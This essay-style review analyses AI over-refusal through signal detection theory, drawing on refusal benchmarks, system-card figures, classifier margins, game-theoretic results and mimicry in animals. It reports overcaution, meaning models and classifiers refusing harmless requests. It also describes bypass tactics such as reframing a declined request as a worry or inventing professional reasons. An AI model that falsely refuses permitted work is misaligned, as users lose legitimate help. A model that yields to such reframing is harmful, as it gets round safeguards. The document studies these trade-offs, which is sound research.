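Dropping the refusal altogether helped more. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on stock refusals declined to explain anything that could "potentially cause harm or damage", while the model trained on reasons alone gave instructions. The second model also answered more of the MaliciousInstruct requests, but even on that less favourable set, its estimated sensitivity rose from 1.8 to 2.1.

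The polite opening in the third row contains no refusal, yet it did nearly as much damage as the apology. This suggests that repetition causes the damage, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the effects of harmful training requests accumulate. An explanation that names the requested act is different each time, and it also gives the model information about what was wrong with the request.

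Kim and Kim also added the stock refusal only where a harmful request contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256 replies. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. It stayed at 88% or above when they chose a different word. The effect was less specific for "money". The share of harmless "money" questions answered fell from 60% to 36% when the chosen word was "money", but it also fell to 42% when they chose any of the other four words. With 50 questions for each word, the difference between 36% and 42% is three questions.

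The evidence from Mistral 7B is less clear. After training on reasons alone, the model answered 75% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 49%, and 4% of AdvBench requests, up from 1%. A change of criterion alone would have raised the AdvBench figure to about 5%, so this looks like little more than an exchange of false alarms for misses. But Kim and Kim also used four harder tests, some with requests disguised to get past safety training. On these, the average rate of harmful answers fell slightly, from 16% to 15%, when a change of criterion alone should have raised it to about 38%. This suggests that the model had become better at telling harmful from harmless, at least on the harder requests.

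### When a partial answer counts as a success

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a much larger set of counterexamples, with about 15,000 training prompts in 44 categories. One language model wrote harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and another tried to judge whether each was really unsafe. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of several other models refused it. They then trained several base models, some on 12,000 general examples alone and some on those plus 1,300 of the new ones.

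Llama 3 8B's score rose from 45% to 65% on harmless OR-Bench prompts and from 57% to 99% on the researchers' own test prompts. Its safety scores on four sets of harmful requests stayed the same or rose. Qwen2.5-7B improved in the same way. By these figures, both models easily pass the strict test.

The scoring makes the result less clear. Zhang and colleagues sorted replies into refusals, full answers and safe partial answers, and counted a safe partial answer as a success for both harmful and harmless prompts. A model that gave everyone a guarded partial answer would score 100% on both, even if it couldn't tell them apart. The training also taught the model to reply in roughly this way, by first distinguishing safe from unsafe readings of the request, then answering the safe one and warning about the other. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a new kind of reply, which might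 be useful, rather than from better discrimination between harmful and harmless prompts.

### Fixes without retraining

Retraining takes time and access to the model, so some researchers try to fix false refusals without it. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) used a method that estimates how much each word in a prompt contributes to a refusal. It picked out the words they had marked as triggers 82% of the time. They then tested three ways of weakening a trigger's influence, using four Llama models. The table gives averages over the four, calculated from the published rates.

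| Fix | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts answered | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Tell the model to ignore the word | 93% | 53% | 1.4 |
| Reduce the model's attention to the word | 96% | 61% | 1.4 |
| Have a language model rephrase the prompt | 98% | 53% | 1.9 |

Every fix made every model answer more unsafe prompts as well as more safe ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the trade-off persists, and none of their fixes passes the strict test. Reducing attention to a word mostly moved the criterion, whereas rephrasing raised the estimated sensitivity in all four models. Rephrasing removed about three quarters of the false refusals and raised unsafe answers by three points. It may work better because it uses a second language model, which has to work out what the request means before restating it.

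A fix for these errors can also make a model's replies worse in other ways. Lu and colleagues tested a method that edits a trained model's internal refusal directions. On Qwen2.5-7B, it did about as well as their own training, with the edited model answering 71% of OR-Bench prompts and responding safely to 93% of harmful prompts. But the judge preferred the edited model's replies to the unedited model's only 36% of the time.

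### Does reasoning change the decision?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which should help them recognize harmless requests that only sound dangerous. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* argues that this reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a reply the model has already chosen. The researchers gave four models 1,000 harmful requests. The reasoning usually stayed safe throughout, and when it became harmful, the answer tended to be more harmful too.

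This is weak evidence that the model's reasoning only justifies an answer already chosen, because the same pattern would appear if the reasoning determined the answer. The requests were also all harmful, so the experiment could not detect cases where reasoning led the model to refuse a harmless request.

To address this, the researchers rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately. On harmful requests, their small model, SEAR-1.5B, earned rewards for reasoning about how to comply, up to a cap, and for then giving a safe answer. On harmless requests, it earned rewards for being helpful. The researchers hoped that exploring the harmful reading of an ambiguous request would make the model better at judging whether that reading was correct.

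SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930 on a combined measure of safety and willingness to answer, compared with 0.892 for a model trained from the same starting point on the same data but rewarded only for its answer. The higher score alone does not show that both errors fell, because the measure is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates. An uneven pair of rates scores higher than an even pair with the same average, and a model that refused everything would score 0.71. A model could go from 0.89 to 0.93 by raising its safety rate from 89% to 99% while answering slightly fewer harmless requests than before.

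A simpler test of whether reasoning matters is to switch it off, as Anthropic did for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, the test report published with the model. The table shows how the rates changed when the models reasoned at length before answering.

| Model and test | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, standard test | 99.53% → 99.74% | 0.80% → 0.56% |
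| Opus 4.5, standard test | 99.57% → 99.82% | 0.74% → 0.93% |
| Sonnet 4.5, harder test | 98.44% → 98.35% | 11.69% → 5.32% |
| Haiku 4.5, harder test | 99.05% → 98.19% | 7.15% → 4.87% |

Switching on reasoning reduced both errors in Opus 4.6. In Sonnet 4.5, it more than halved false refusals with no detectable loss of safety. These results suggest that reasoning does more than endorse a decision already made. It can remove some false alarms without new information about the request, but it does not do so reliably. It made Opus 4.5 more cautious with both harmful and harmless requests, and it made Haiku 4.5 less cautious.

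### Successive versions of Claude

Each of these system cards reports results for a new model and its predecessor on the same requests, which makes the comparison much cleaner than one between developers. The first row below comes from Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Opus 4.1, the second from the card for Opus 4.5, and the rest from the card for Opus 4.6.

| Models compared | Test | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmless requests refused |
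|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 → Opus 4.1 | English | 97.27% → 98.76% | 0.05% → 0.08% |
| Opus 4.1 → Opus 4.5 | Six languages | 99.14% → 99.78% | 0.13% → 0.23% |
| Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | Seven languages | 99.69% → 99.64% | 0.83% → 0.68% |
| Opus 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | Harder, English | 99.28% → 99.18% | 0.83% → 0.04% |
| Sonnet 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | Seven languages | 97.95% → 99.64% | 0.09% → 0.68% |
| Sonnet 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | Harder, English | 98.40% → 99.18% | 8.50% → 0.04% |

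Opus 4.1 gave fewer than half as many harmful responses as Opus 4, and its tiny rise in false refusals was well within the margin of error. The next model gave fewer harmful responses but more false refusals. On the harder test, Opus 4.6 refused about a twentieth as many harmless requests as Opus 4.5, but its share of safe responses fell by a tenth of a percentage point. That drop is statistically significant because the test was so large, but Anthropic's staff found no meaningful difference in safety when they read the responses.

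The last two rows compare the same two models and seem to conflict. Sonnet 4.5 refused fewer harmless requests than Opus 4.6 on the standard test but about 200 times as many on the harder one, which adds elaborate justifications to harmless questions. In one example, a medical student describes a hospital placement, a supervisor and a recent chemical spill, then asks which symptoms doctors look for after chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 treated the detail as a possible attempt to seem legitimate and declined. Opus 4.6 focused on the question, which is harmless whoever asks it, and answered.

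False refusals like this one are a clear case of immature training, because the request contained everything the model needed. But in the harder test, Anthropic disguised the purpose of the harmful requests and added justifications only to the harmless ones, so the results don't show whether Opus 4.6 would be too trusting of a harmful request with a long, plausible justification.

Comparing figures from different cards can be misleading. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests in the tests on its own card and 0.83% in those on the next card, although the model had not changed. In between, Anthropic had added requests in Hindi and a new category on powerful explosives. The reported rate rose more than eightfold from Opus 4.1 (0.08%, in the first row) to Opus 4.6 (0.68%), but much of that increase probably comes from changes in the tests.

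The standard test uses translations of the same requests, so it also shows how much a model's caution can depend on language, which is irrelevant to whether a request is harmful. Opus 4.6 refused 0.37% of harmless requests in English and 1.09% in Arabic. It responded safely to 99.11% of harmful requests in English and 99.87% in Arabic. On these figures, translating a request into Arabic has much the same effect as lowering the criterion for refusal. Early in the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic also noticed too many false refusals, traced them to prompts that contained images, and reduced them with further training.

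Results for later models are also mixed. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 kept a high rate of safe responses while refusing about as few harmless requests as any recent model. On cybersecurity tasks in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more of the legitimate ones.

### False alarms that a developer chooses

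For its most capable models, Anthropic also relies on classifiers, separate programs that check what passes between user and model and can block it. These can raise false alarms however well the model itself has learned. Anthropic reports very low rates of false refusal for Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its general usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. Outside testers reported much higher refusal rates in the subjects that the classifiers guard. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test made up of long tasks, reported that the model refused about 35% of the tasks. Both tested useful work, so most of the refusals were presumably false alarms.

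Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, is better at cybersecurity and could therefore do more damage if misused. In response, Anthropic gave its cybersecurity classifiers "a wider safety margin", and says they will continue to block some harmless uses as a result. The classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's.

This choice of criterion is deliberate, and the formula for the best threshold shows why it can be reasonable. In the earlier example with 10,000 requests and a sensitivity of 3, the best policy refused 416 harmless requests and caught 90 of the 100 harmful ones. If misses became ten times as bad, the best policy would refuse about 1,670 harmless requests and catch 98 harmful ones. A lower threshold would also be justified if false alarms were less harmful. When Fable 5 declined part of a task on Agents' Last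 Exam, it passed the work to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the user lost some quality instead of the whole answer.

Anthropic is still trying to lower the classifiers' false-positive rate, so it evidently does not regard the current number of false alarms as fixed. Further training of the underlying model would not be enough to remove them, because they come from classifiers on top of the model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model, and that Fable is the one with the classifiers.

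## What error remains when the same request can come from a well-meaning or a malicious person?

After launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic updated its biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. The classifier still blocks dual-use requests, which may come from researchers or from people who want to hurt someone.

Suppose 1,000 people send a model the same question in the same words, and 20 of them mean harm.

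| Policy | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 980 | 0 |
| Refuse a random half | 490 | 10 |
| Answer everyone | 0 | 20 |

If the model refuses a different share of these identical requests at random, the mix of false alarms and misses changes, but on average it still refuses the same share of malicious people as of harmless ones. Its sensitivity within this group, meaning its ability to tell the two apart, is therefore zero. A keyword filter can improve by taking the rest of the sentence into account, but this model already uses the whole request. Training can't raise its sensitivity here as long as the text is the policy's only input.

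If 20 of every 1,000 people making the request are malicious, refusing everyone is better when a miss is more than 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and answering everyone is better when a miss is less than 49 times as bad. Refusing at random never does better on average than the better of those two policies.

The argument requires only that differences in wording give no clue to what people intend, so it doesn't matter that they rarely type exactly the same sentence. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might send to fix the flaws or an attacker to exploit them. OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions on such requests have caused friction for people working in good faith.

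One miss can do more harm than another even when the evidence about intent is the same. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but it doesn't try to block all vulnerability finding. An attacker gains little from an answer that is easy to get elsewhere, so giving that answer does less harm.

### Advice that both sides can read

So far, the model could only refuse or answer. But it might be able to give an answer that helps the well-meaning person and is useless to the malicious one. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study when such an answer exists.

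In one example, a user asked Claude Opus 5.5 for things to say that would make a coworker unhappy, and the model declined. The user then wrote that they suspected a coworker of planning to do this to them, and asked what to expect. This time the model gave a list, which included publicly correcting someone on small things. Anyone whose first request is declined can claim the same suspicion and get the list.

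In their model, an AI advises a defender and an attacker who play a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Both players know the rules and payoffs, but working out the best way to play may take more computation than they can manage, so advice can help.

Suppose a defender has one guard for two gates, and an attacker chooses a gate without knowing where the guard is. An attack on the guarded gate fails. An attack on the unguarded gate succeeds, and the defender loses 1 if it is the north gate or 3 if it is the south gate. If the guard always stood at the same gate, the attacker could choose the other, so the defender should place the guard at random. If the guard is at the north gate with probability p, the defender's expected loss is 1 − p from an attack on the north gate and 3p from an attack on the south gate. The defender minimizes the larger of these losses by making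 them equal, at p = 1/4. The expected loss is then 3/4 whichever gate the attacker chooses.

This is the defender's maximin strategy, the one with the best guaranteed average result whatever the attacker does. The attacker's equivalent is the minimax strategy. Both are easy to work out for two gates, but may be much harder to find when each side has thousands of options.

Theorem 2 of the paper proves that three conditions cannot all hold:

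- **Maximal helpfulness:** in every game of the kind considered, the advice lets the defender compute a maximin strategy.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness:** in at least one of those games, the advice does not let the attacker compute a minimax strategy.
- **No situational awareness:** the AI doesn't know who is asking, so both players can get the same advice and everything they need to understand it.

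Suppose the AI is maximally helpful and doesn't know who is asking. The attacker then gets the same advice as the defender, and the theorem assumes that the attacker can solve any problem the defender can. The attacker can therefore compute the defender's strategy, which in the example is to guard the north gate a quarter of the time.

The attacker's best strategy uses only the attacks that do best against the defender's strategy. Here both do equally well, and the attacker mixes them in proportions that make the defender's options equally bad. If the attacker goes north with probability q, the defender loses 3(1 − q) on average by guarding the north gate and q by guarding the south. Setting these equal gives q = 3/4.

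A larger game has more of these equations, but they are all linear. The theorem covers "generic" games, which have no coincidental ties between payoffs, and in these games the equations have exactly one solution. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can solve every problem in a class called DET, which includes solving such equations. The attacker can therefore find a minimax strategy in every game, which violates the second condition.

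The result matters only if finding a good strategy from scratch is harder than solving linear equations, because otherwise the attacker would not need advice. Computer scientists believe it is harder but have not proved it.

Mattsson and colleagues also prove a version for a game in which the defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets. The attacker's best strategy depends on whether the resources can be split into two equally strong groups. This can be extremely hard to determine when there are many resources, but advice to the defender on how to divide them also gives the attacker the answer.

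The theorem shows that public advice teaches the attacker to play well, but this is a weak sense of harm, because the defender may be no worse off than with no advice. A defender who follows the advice about the gates loses 3/4 on average whichever gate the attacker chooses, so the attacker gains nothing against that defender by knowing the minimax strategy too. Knowing it helps against defenders who play badly, because it guarantees the attacker an average of at least 3/4 against anyone.

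It also rules out only an extreme case, in which the defender gets full help in every game and the attacker is denied full help in at least one. It doesn't show how much harm would remain if the advice were slightly less helpful.

### When a public answer helps only one side

In the paper's second model, the AI knows a fact that neither player knows. In one game, a treasure worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two places, and each player searches one of them. If only one player finds it, that player keeps it all. Otherwise, each gets 1/2.

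Without advice, each player expects to get 1/2. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, the defender always finds it. Half the time the attacker searches the wrong place and the defender gets 1, and half the time both find it and split it, so the defender's average rises to 3/4. But if the AI tells both players, both find it and get 1/2 each. Public advice cannot help the defender here, because knowing the location is equally useful to both sides.

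Another game, in the paper's Proposition 6, gives the opposite result. It has four equally likely situations. In two of them, only the defender's choice affects who wins, and in the other two, only the attacker's does.

In this example, a shopkeeper faces a thief. On half of all nights, the shopkeeper is safe only if they switch on the right one of two alarms. On the other nights, the thief succeeds only if they try the right one of two windows. The AI knows which kind of night it is and which alarm or window is right. The table gives the shopkeeper's chance of winning.

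| What decides the outcome | AI announces nothing | AI announces everything | AI announces only the right alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopkeeper's choice of alarm | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| The thief's choice of window | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Average over all nights | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Announcing everything helps each side equally often. If the AI announces only the alarm, it helps the shopkeeper as much as private advice would and lowers the thief's average from 1/2 to 1/4, without needing to know who is listening. On window nights, the thief can infer from the AI's silence what kind of night it is, but not which window to try.

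Whether a dual-use request forces a trade-off therefore depends on whether well-meaning and malicious people need the same fact. If they do, as in the treasure game, an answer that helps one helps the other. Otherwise, a careful answer may help only the well-meaning person. Anthropic's cybersecurity categories include both cases. Installing security patches helps defenders and offers attackers little, whereas writing a program to exploit a flaw is useful both to attackers and to the professionals who test a system's defences.

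Mattsson and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Conitzer, Deng and Dughmi that computing the best public announcement is NP-hard even for a restricted class of security games, so there is probably no efficient method that always finds the best facts to announce.

Silence can also reveal too much. In another example, which is not zero-sum, a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the attacker doesn't know which, it makes a minor attack and the defender gets 2. An AI that can reveal that a defender is strong will do so, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack, so a weak defender gets −10. The defender's average falls from 2 to −3.5, although the AI was trying to help. The defender would do better if the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing.

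### What the assumptions exclude

Most conversations with a chatbot are not zero-sum games. A parent who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix isn't competing with a poisoner who asks the same thing. Mattsson and colleagues chose zero-sum games because "helpful" and "harmful" have precise meanings there, and do not suggest that most real situations are zero-sum.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker is at least as capable as the defender. An answer that only a well-equipped security team could use might help defenders more than attackers, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

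The players in these models interact only once, and the AI has no record of earlier conversations and shares no secret code with the defender. The theorem no longer applies if the AI can check someone's identity or ask questions that only a genuine victim could easily answer, because it then has some situational awareness.

The argument about 1,000 identical requests doesn't assume a zero-sum game or anything about anyone's computing power. However, it covers only policies that either refuse or answer fully, so it doesn't show that a partial answer would fail.

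### How imitation creates overlap

Harmful and harmless cases can look alike because one imitates the other. In Batesian mimicry, which Bates described in 1862, a harmless species evolves to resemble a harmful one, and predators avoid both. Many hoverflies, for example, have a wasp's black and yellow stripes but no sting. For a bird, avoiding a hoverfly because it looks like a wasp is a false alarm, and attacking a wasp is a miss.

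Biologists use signal detection theory to work out which prey a predator should attack. *Learning to avoid aposematic prey* (Lynn, 2005) models this choice. The predator gains 1 by eating a harmless animal, loses 1 by attacking a harmful one, and gains or loses nothing by avoiding either. The two kinds of prey are either fairly distinct (a sensitivity of 2) or close mimics (a sensitivity of 0.5). These settings give the following best policies.

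| Share of prey that is harmful | Sensitivity (d′) | Harmful prey avoided | Harmless prey avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 67% | 6% |
| 25% | 0.5 | 3% | 1% |
| 75% | 2 | 94% | 33% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 99% | 97% |

When harmless prey closely resemble harmful prey, a predator's best policy is to attack nearly everything if harmful prey are rare and avoid nearly everything if they are common. This is almost the same choice as with the 1,000 identical requests. The closer the resemblance, the more the predator should rely on how common harmful prey are rather than on how an individual animal looks.

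Real mimics are often less convincing than this. For *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* (2025), Taylor, Watson and colleagues made model insects that blended various flies with the common wasp. They first trained wild great tits to expect a mealworm in small dishes with a model fly on the lid and nothing in dishes with a model wasp. Then they added dishes with the blends on their lids, all containing mealworms.

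After about ten days, the birds were opening dishes marked with even the most wasp-like blends (75% wasp) sooner than dishes marked with wasps. These blends looked more like wasps to the human eye than any existing hoverfly does. The birds still opened these dishes later than those marked with less wasp-like blends, although the reward was the same. So their remaining caution does not show that they couldn't tell the blends from wasps.

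A wrong choice wasted only a little of the birds' time, whereas a real wasp can sting. *The evolution of imperfect mimicry* (Sherratt, 2002) uses a signal detection model to show that when attacking the harmful species seriously harms a predator, a mimic beyond a certain level of resemblance gains little from looking more like that species, because predators already leave the mimic alone. *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection* (Kikuchi and Pfennig, 2013) reviews 11 explanations for imperfect mimicry and finds the most support for this kind, though researchers have studied only a few species thoroughly. A bird may therefore avoid many hoverflies that it could learn to distinguish from wasps.

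Overlap also depends on the observer. Taylor and colleagues found that crab spiders and mantises were worse than birds at distinguishing the same kinds of insects.

### When the harmful imitate the harmless

Malicious users of a language model want to seem harmless, so they are more like cuckoos than hoverflies, which look dangerous. Cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests, and the host has to remove the cuckoo's egg without throwing out its own.

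*When perfection isn't enough* uses simulations to predict that drongos reject 93.7% of African cuckoo eggs, even though these look almost exactly like drongo eggs in general. Each female drongo's eggs have their own markings, and a cuckoo is unlikely to lay an egg that matches those in a particular nest. If all drongo eggs looked alike, the predicted rejection rate would fall to 35.9%. Similarly, a policy can detect a harmful case that resembles harmless cases in general if it has information about the particular case.

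In the experiments in *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?*, by contrast, Oriental reed warblers accepted every egg from another member of their own species. This may be because, when a bird is unsure, throwing out its own egg is a worse mistake than keeping another bird's.

Imitators can also adapt to the policy. *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* reports that American robins were more likely to reject a deep blue egg after finding an artificial cowbird egg in their nest. They rejected the blue egg in 18 of 23 nests, compared with 9 of 20 nests where the earlier egg had resembled their own. In the researchers' model, when hosts learn this way, selection favours parasites whose eggs are harder to recognize.

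People can adapt to a classifier much faster than eggs can evolve. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification, in which people change the information a classifier receives to get the result they want. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) gives the example of loan applicants who open or close bank accounts to raise their credit scores. They may try this even if the lender keeps its rule secret. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) sets out the standard model, in which each person weighs the benefit of a better result against the drawbacks of making the change.

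In the earlier example of 1,000 people with the same question, suppose each person can now add a reason for asking. At first, 60% of the harmless people give a professional reason, compared with 10% of the malicious ones. A model that answers only people who give such a reason refuses 392 of the 980 harmless people and 18 of the 20 malicious ones, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.5.

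Then the malicious people notice the rule, and 18 of the 20 give a professional reason. The unchanged model still refuses 392 harmless people but now only 2 malicious ones, so its sensitivity falls to about −1.0, which is worse than guessing. If harmless people also learn to give a reason, the model again receives identical requests from both groups.

A policy's sensitivity therefore depends on how people respond to it as well as on how well it has learned. A test with a fixed set of prompts can overestimate how well the policy will do once people adapt. The effect is smaller when imitation is difficult. As Mattsson and colleagues point out, an attacker has reason to pose as a defender only if the advice is worth more than the effort. Inventing a story about a coworker takes little effort, but keeping up a false identity over many conversations could take a lot.

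### How common are these requests?

Almost any question could come from someone with bad intentions. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to refusals, gives both harmless and malicious reasons for asking questions as ordinary as how to check someone's academic achievements. Whether to refuse such requests should depend on how often malicious people actually send them, and whether the harm they could do would justify refusing everyone else.

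Nobody seems to have measured this error for a representative sample of conversations. Researchers would need to know why each person asked, which conversation records rarely show.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates for 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Beam refused 2.3% of them, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of these refusals may have been correct, so each figure is an upper limit on the share of prompts the model falsely refused outright.

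These figures don't set an upper limit on how many of the prompts were dual-use, because the models may have answered most of the dual-use ones. WildChat also leaves out toxic prompts, and the researchers removed exact duplicates, so the sample can't show how often different people send identical prompts.

Tech Jack Solutions reports that, in Anthropic's early data on Fable 5, classifiers passed requests to a less capable model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes both correct interventions and false alarms, some of which Anthropic chose to accept by setting a wide safety margin.

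There is better evidence that malicious people use these models. Anthropic (2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. But case studies don't show how many well-meaning people sent similar requests.

A low average false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate for a few users. According to Anthropic, some of the riskiest dual-use tasks in cybersecurity, such as breaking into a system to test its defences, are part of professionals' daily work. Whether the work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and whether they have permission. Anthropic expects Fable 5's classifiers to block such tasks until it has better ways to restrict access to people it knows are trustworthy. A security tester may therefore face false alarms every day that most users never see.

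## Can more information or a wider choice of responses remove the trade-off?

The argument about 1,000 identical requests was based on the assumptions that a model must either refuse or answer in full, and that it has no information beyond the text. Developers can relax both assumptions by training models to give partial answers and by finding out more about the people who ask.

A partial answer is useful if it keeps a larger share of the benefit than of the harm. For the same 1,000 people, 20 of them malicious, suppose a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Refusing everyone and answering everyone then each produce a total loss equivalent to 980 false alarms. Now suppose the model can give everyone a general answer that provides 60% of what the harmless people need but only 10% of what the malicious ones need. The loss to harmless people is 392 and the harm from malicious ones is 98,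 so the total falls by half, to 490. With these figures, the general answer is the best of the three options whenever a miss is between about 22 and 294 times as bad as a false alarm.

If the general answer also gave the malicious people 60% of what they need, the total would be 980 again, no better than refusing at random. In both cases the model treats everyone alike, so it is no better at telling people apart. As with the shopkeeper and the thief, the improvement depends entirely on finding an answer worth more to one group than the other.

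### Rewarding safe help

OpenAI trained earlier models, such as o3, to judge whether a request was acceptable and then either comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* shows that this judgement can change with the wording of the request. When a prompt asked for the electrical details of igniting a firework charge from a distance, in the style of an engineering exercise, o3 answered in full, but it refused to give the same details when the prompt began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance". Neither wording shows whether the person runs firework displays or wants to build a bomb.

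For GPT-5, OpenAI used safe-completion training, which judges the reply instead of the request. In the reinforcement learning stage, each reply to a safety-related prompt earns the reward

r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply that fully obeys OpenAI's content policy has a safety of 1, a severe violation has 0, and minor violations fall in between. Helpfulness is high if the reply does what the user asked, or if it helps in another way, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting an alternative. The scores below are invented.

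| Reply to the firework request | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General guidance | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| General guidance with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

This reward encourages replies that are better than either full instructions or a bare refusal. But because it multiplies the two scores, a slightly unsafe reply can earn more than a completely safe one if it is helpful enough. Training therefore still trades one error against the other, at a rate that depends on how the graders score minor violations.

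GPT-5 declined to give figures for the firework request. It pointed to safety standards and offered to draft questions for the supplier, which gives a professional some help but not the calculation.

To isolate the effect of the training, OpenAI's researchers made two versions of a smaller reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, which another model had sorted by apparent intent. They also compared GPT-5 with o3, although those two models differ in many other ways.

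| Apparent intent | Safety (controlled pair) | Helpfulness of safe replies, on a scale from 1 to 4 (controlled pair) | Safety (GPT-5 compared with o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher |

The largest gain in helpfulness came on prompts that seemed malicious, where refusing is usually right. A bare refusal scores 1 on the scale and safety advice scores 2, so a model can gain a point on these prompts while still refusing. The gain is therefore weak evidence of fewer false alarms, but it is some evidence, because the model that sorted the prompts tended to label arguably dual-use ones as malicious. Gains were small on prompts that seemed benign or dual-use.

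The results for biology are more encouraging. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the safe-completion version was as safe as the other version and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. Unsafe replies were also less serious. Of the biology replies that the grader judged unsafe, 43% of o3's could have led to moderate or severe harm, compared with 15% of GPT-5's.

Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic grading. They compared the controlled pair's replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies as safe, compared with 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time, and the other version's more helpful 30% of the time. So by their judgement too, partial answers can make replies more helpful without making them more harmful.

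### Is a vaguer answer safer?

A partial answer can discuss the subject in general terms and leave out the instructions. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how safe such answers are. They built 115 sets of prompts, one per task. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the request, matched for subject and level of detail, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four people checked them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the replies of 20 models.

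The table shows the replies to dual-use prompts, averaged over the models. Outright refusals were very rare.

| Kind of reply | Share of replies | Share of these judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the original request | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 22% | 52% |

General answers were unsafe at least as often as direct ones, so generality is a poor sign of safety. Uppaal and colleagues explain that an answer without any steps can still reveal a weak point or how something works. But models may have given general answers mainly to the riskiest prompts, so making a particular answer vaguer could still make it less dangerous.

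Helping with a safer version of the task worked much better. This is partly true by definition, since a reply counts as a safer version only if it moves away from the risky request. But it may also move away from what a well-meaning person needed. For example, someone with permission to test a company's defences may get good advice on strengthening passwords instead of help with testing, and an evaluation that counts only refusals would not record this as a false alarm.

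Even so, safe replies need not be much less useful. When a model replied safely to both the benign and the dual-use version of a task, its helpfulness was only 0.04 lower on the dual-use version, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the drop in scores on dual-use prompts came from unsafe replies, which scored zero however helpful they were.

Some of those unsafe replies look like failures of training. On average, models replied safely to all five wordings of a dual-use prompt in 53% of sets and unsafely to all five in 21%. In the other 25%, safety depended on the wording, although the meaning was the same. Uppaal and colleagues also showed models the prompts they had answered unsafely and asked what kind of response was appropriate. More than half the time, GPT-5.4 correctly answered that it should have limited its reply or refused, so it had the information it needed to reply safely but hadn't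 used it.

### Asking before deciding

A model can also put off the decision. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow analysed this option for machines that recognize patterns, such as printed characters. A machine that sets doubtful characters aside for a person to read makes fewer errors but leaves more characters unread. Chow showed that the best rule is to set a case aside when the best guess has more than a certain chance of being wrong. If all errors are equally bad, that chance equals the loss from setting a case aside divided by the loss from an error.

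The forager who judges berries by colour can do the same. If half of all berries are poisonous and both kinds of error are equally bad, the forager does best to avoid red and orange berries and eat yellow and green ones. The forager then wrongly eats the 33% of yellow berries that are poisonous, and wrongly avoids the 24% of orange berries and 3% of red ones that are safe.

| Colours set aside | Berries left undecided | Berries misjudged |
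|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.5% |
| Yellow | 22.5% | 5% |
| Yellow and orange | 39% | 1% |
| Yellow, orange and red | 70% | 0% |

If setting a berry aside is 30% as bad as misjudging it, the forager should set aside only the yellow berries. If it is 10% as bad, the forager should set aside the orange ones too.

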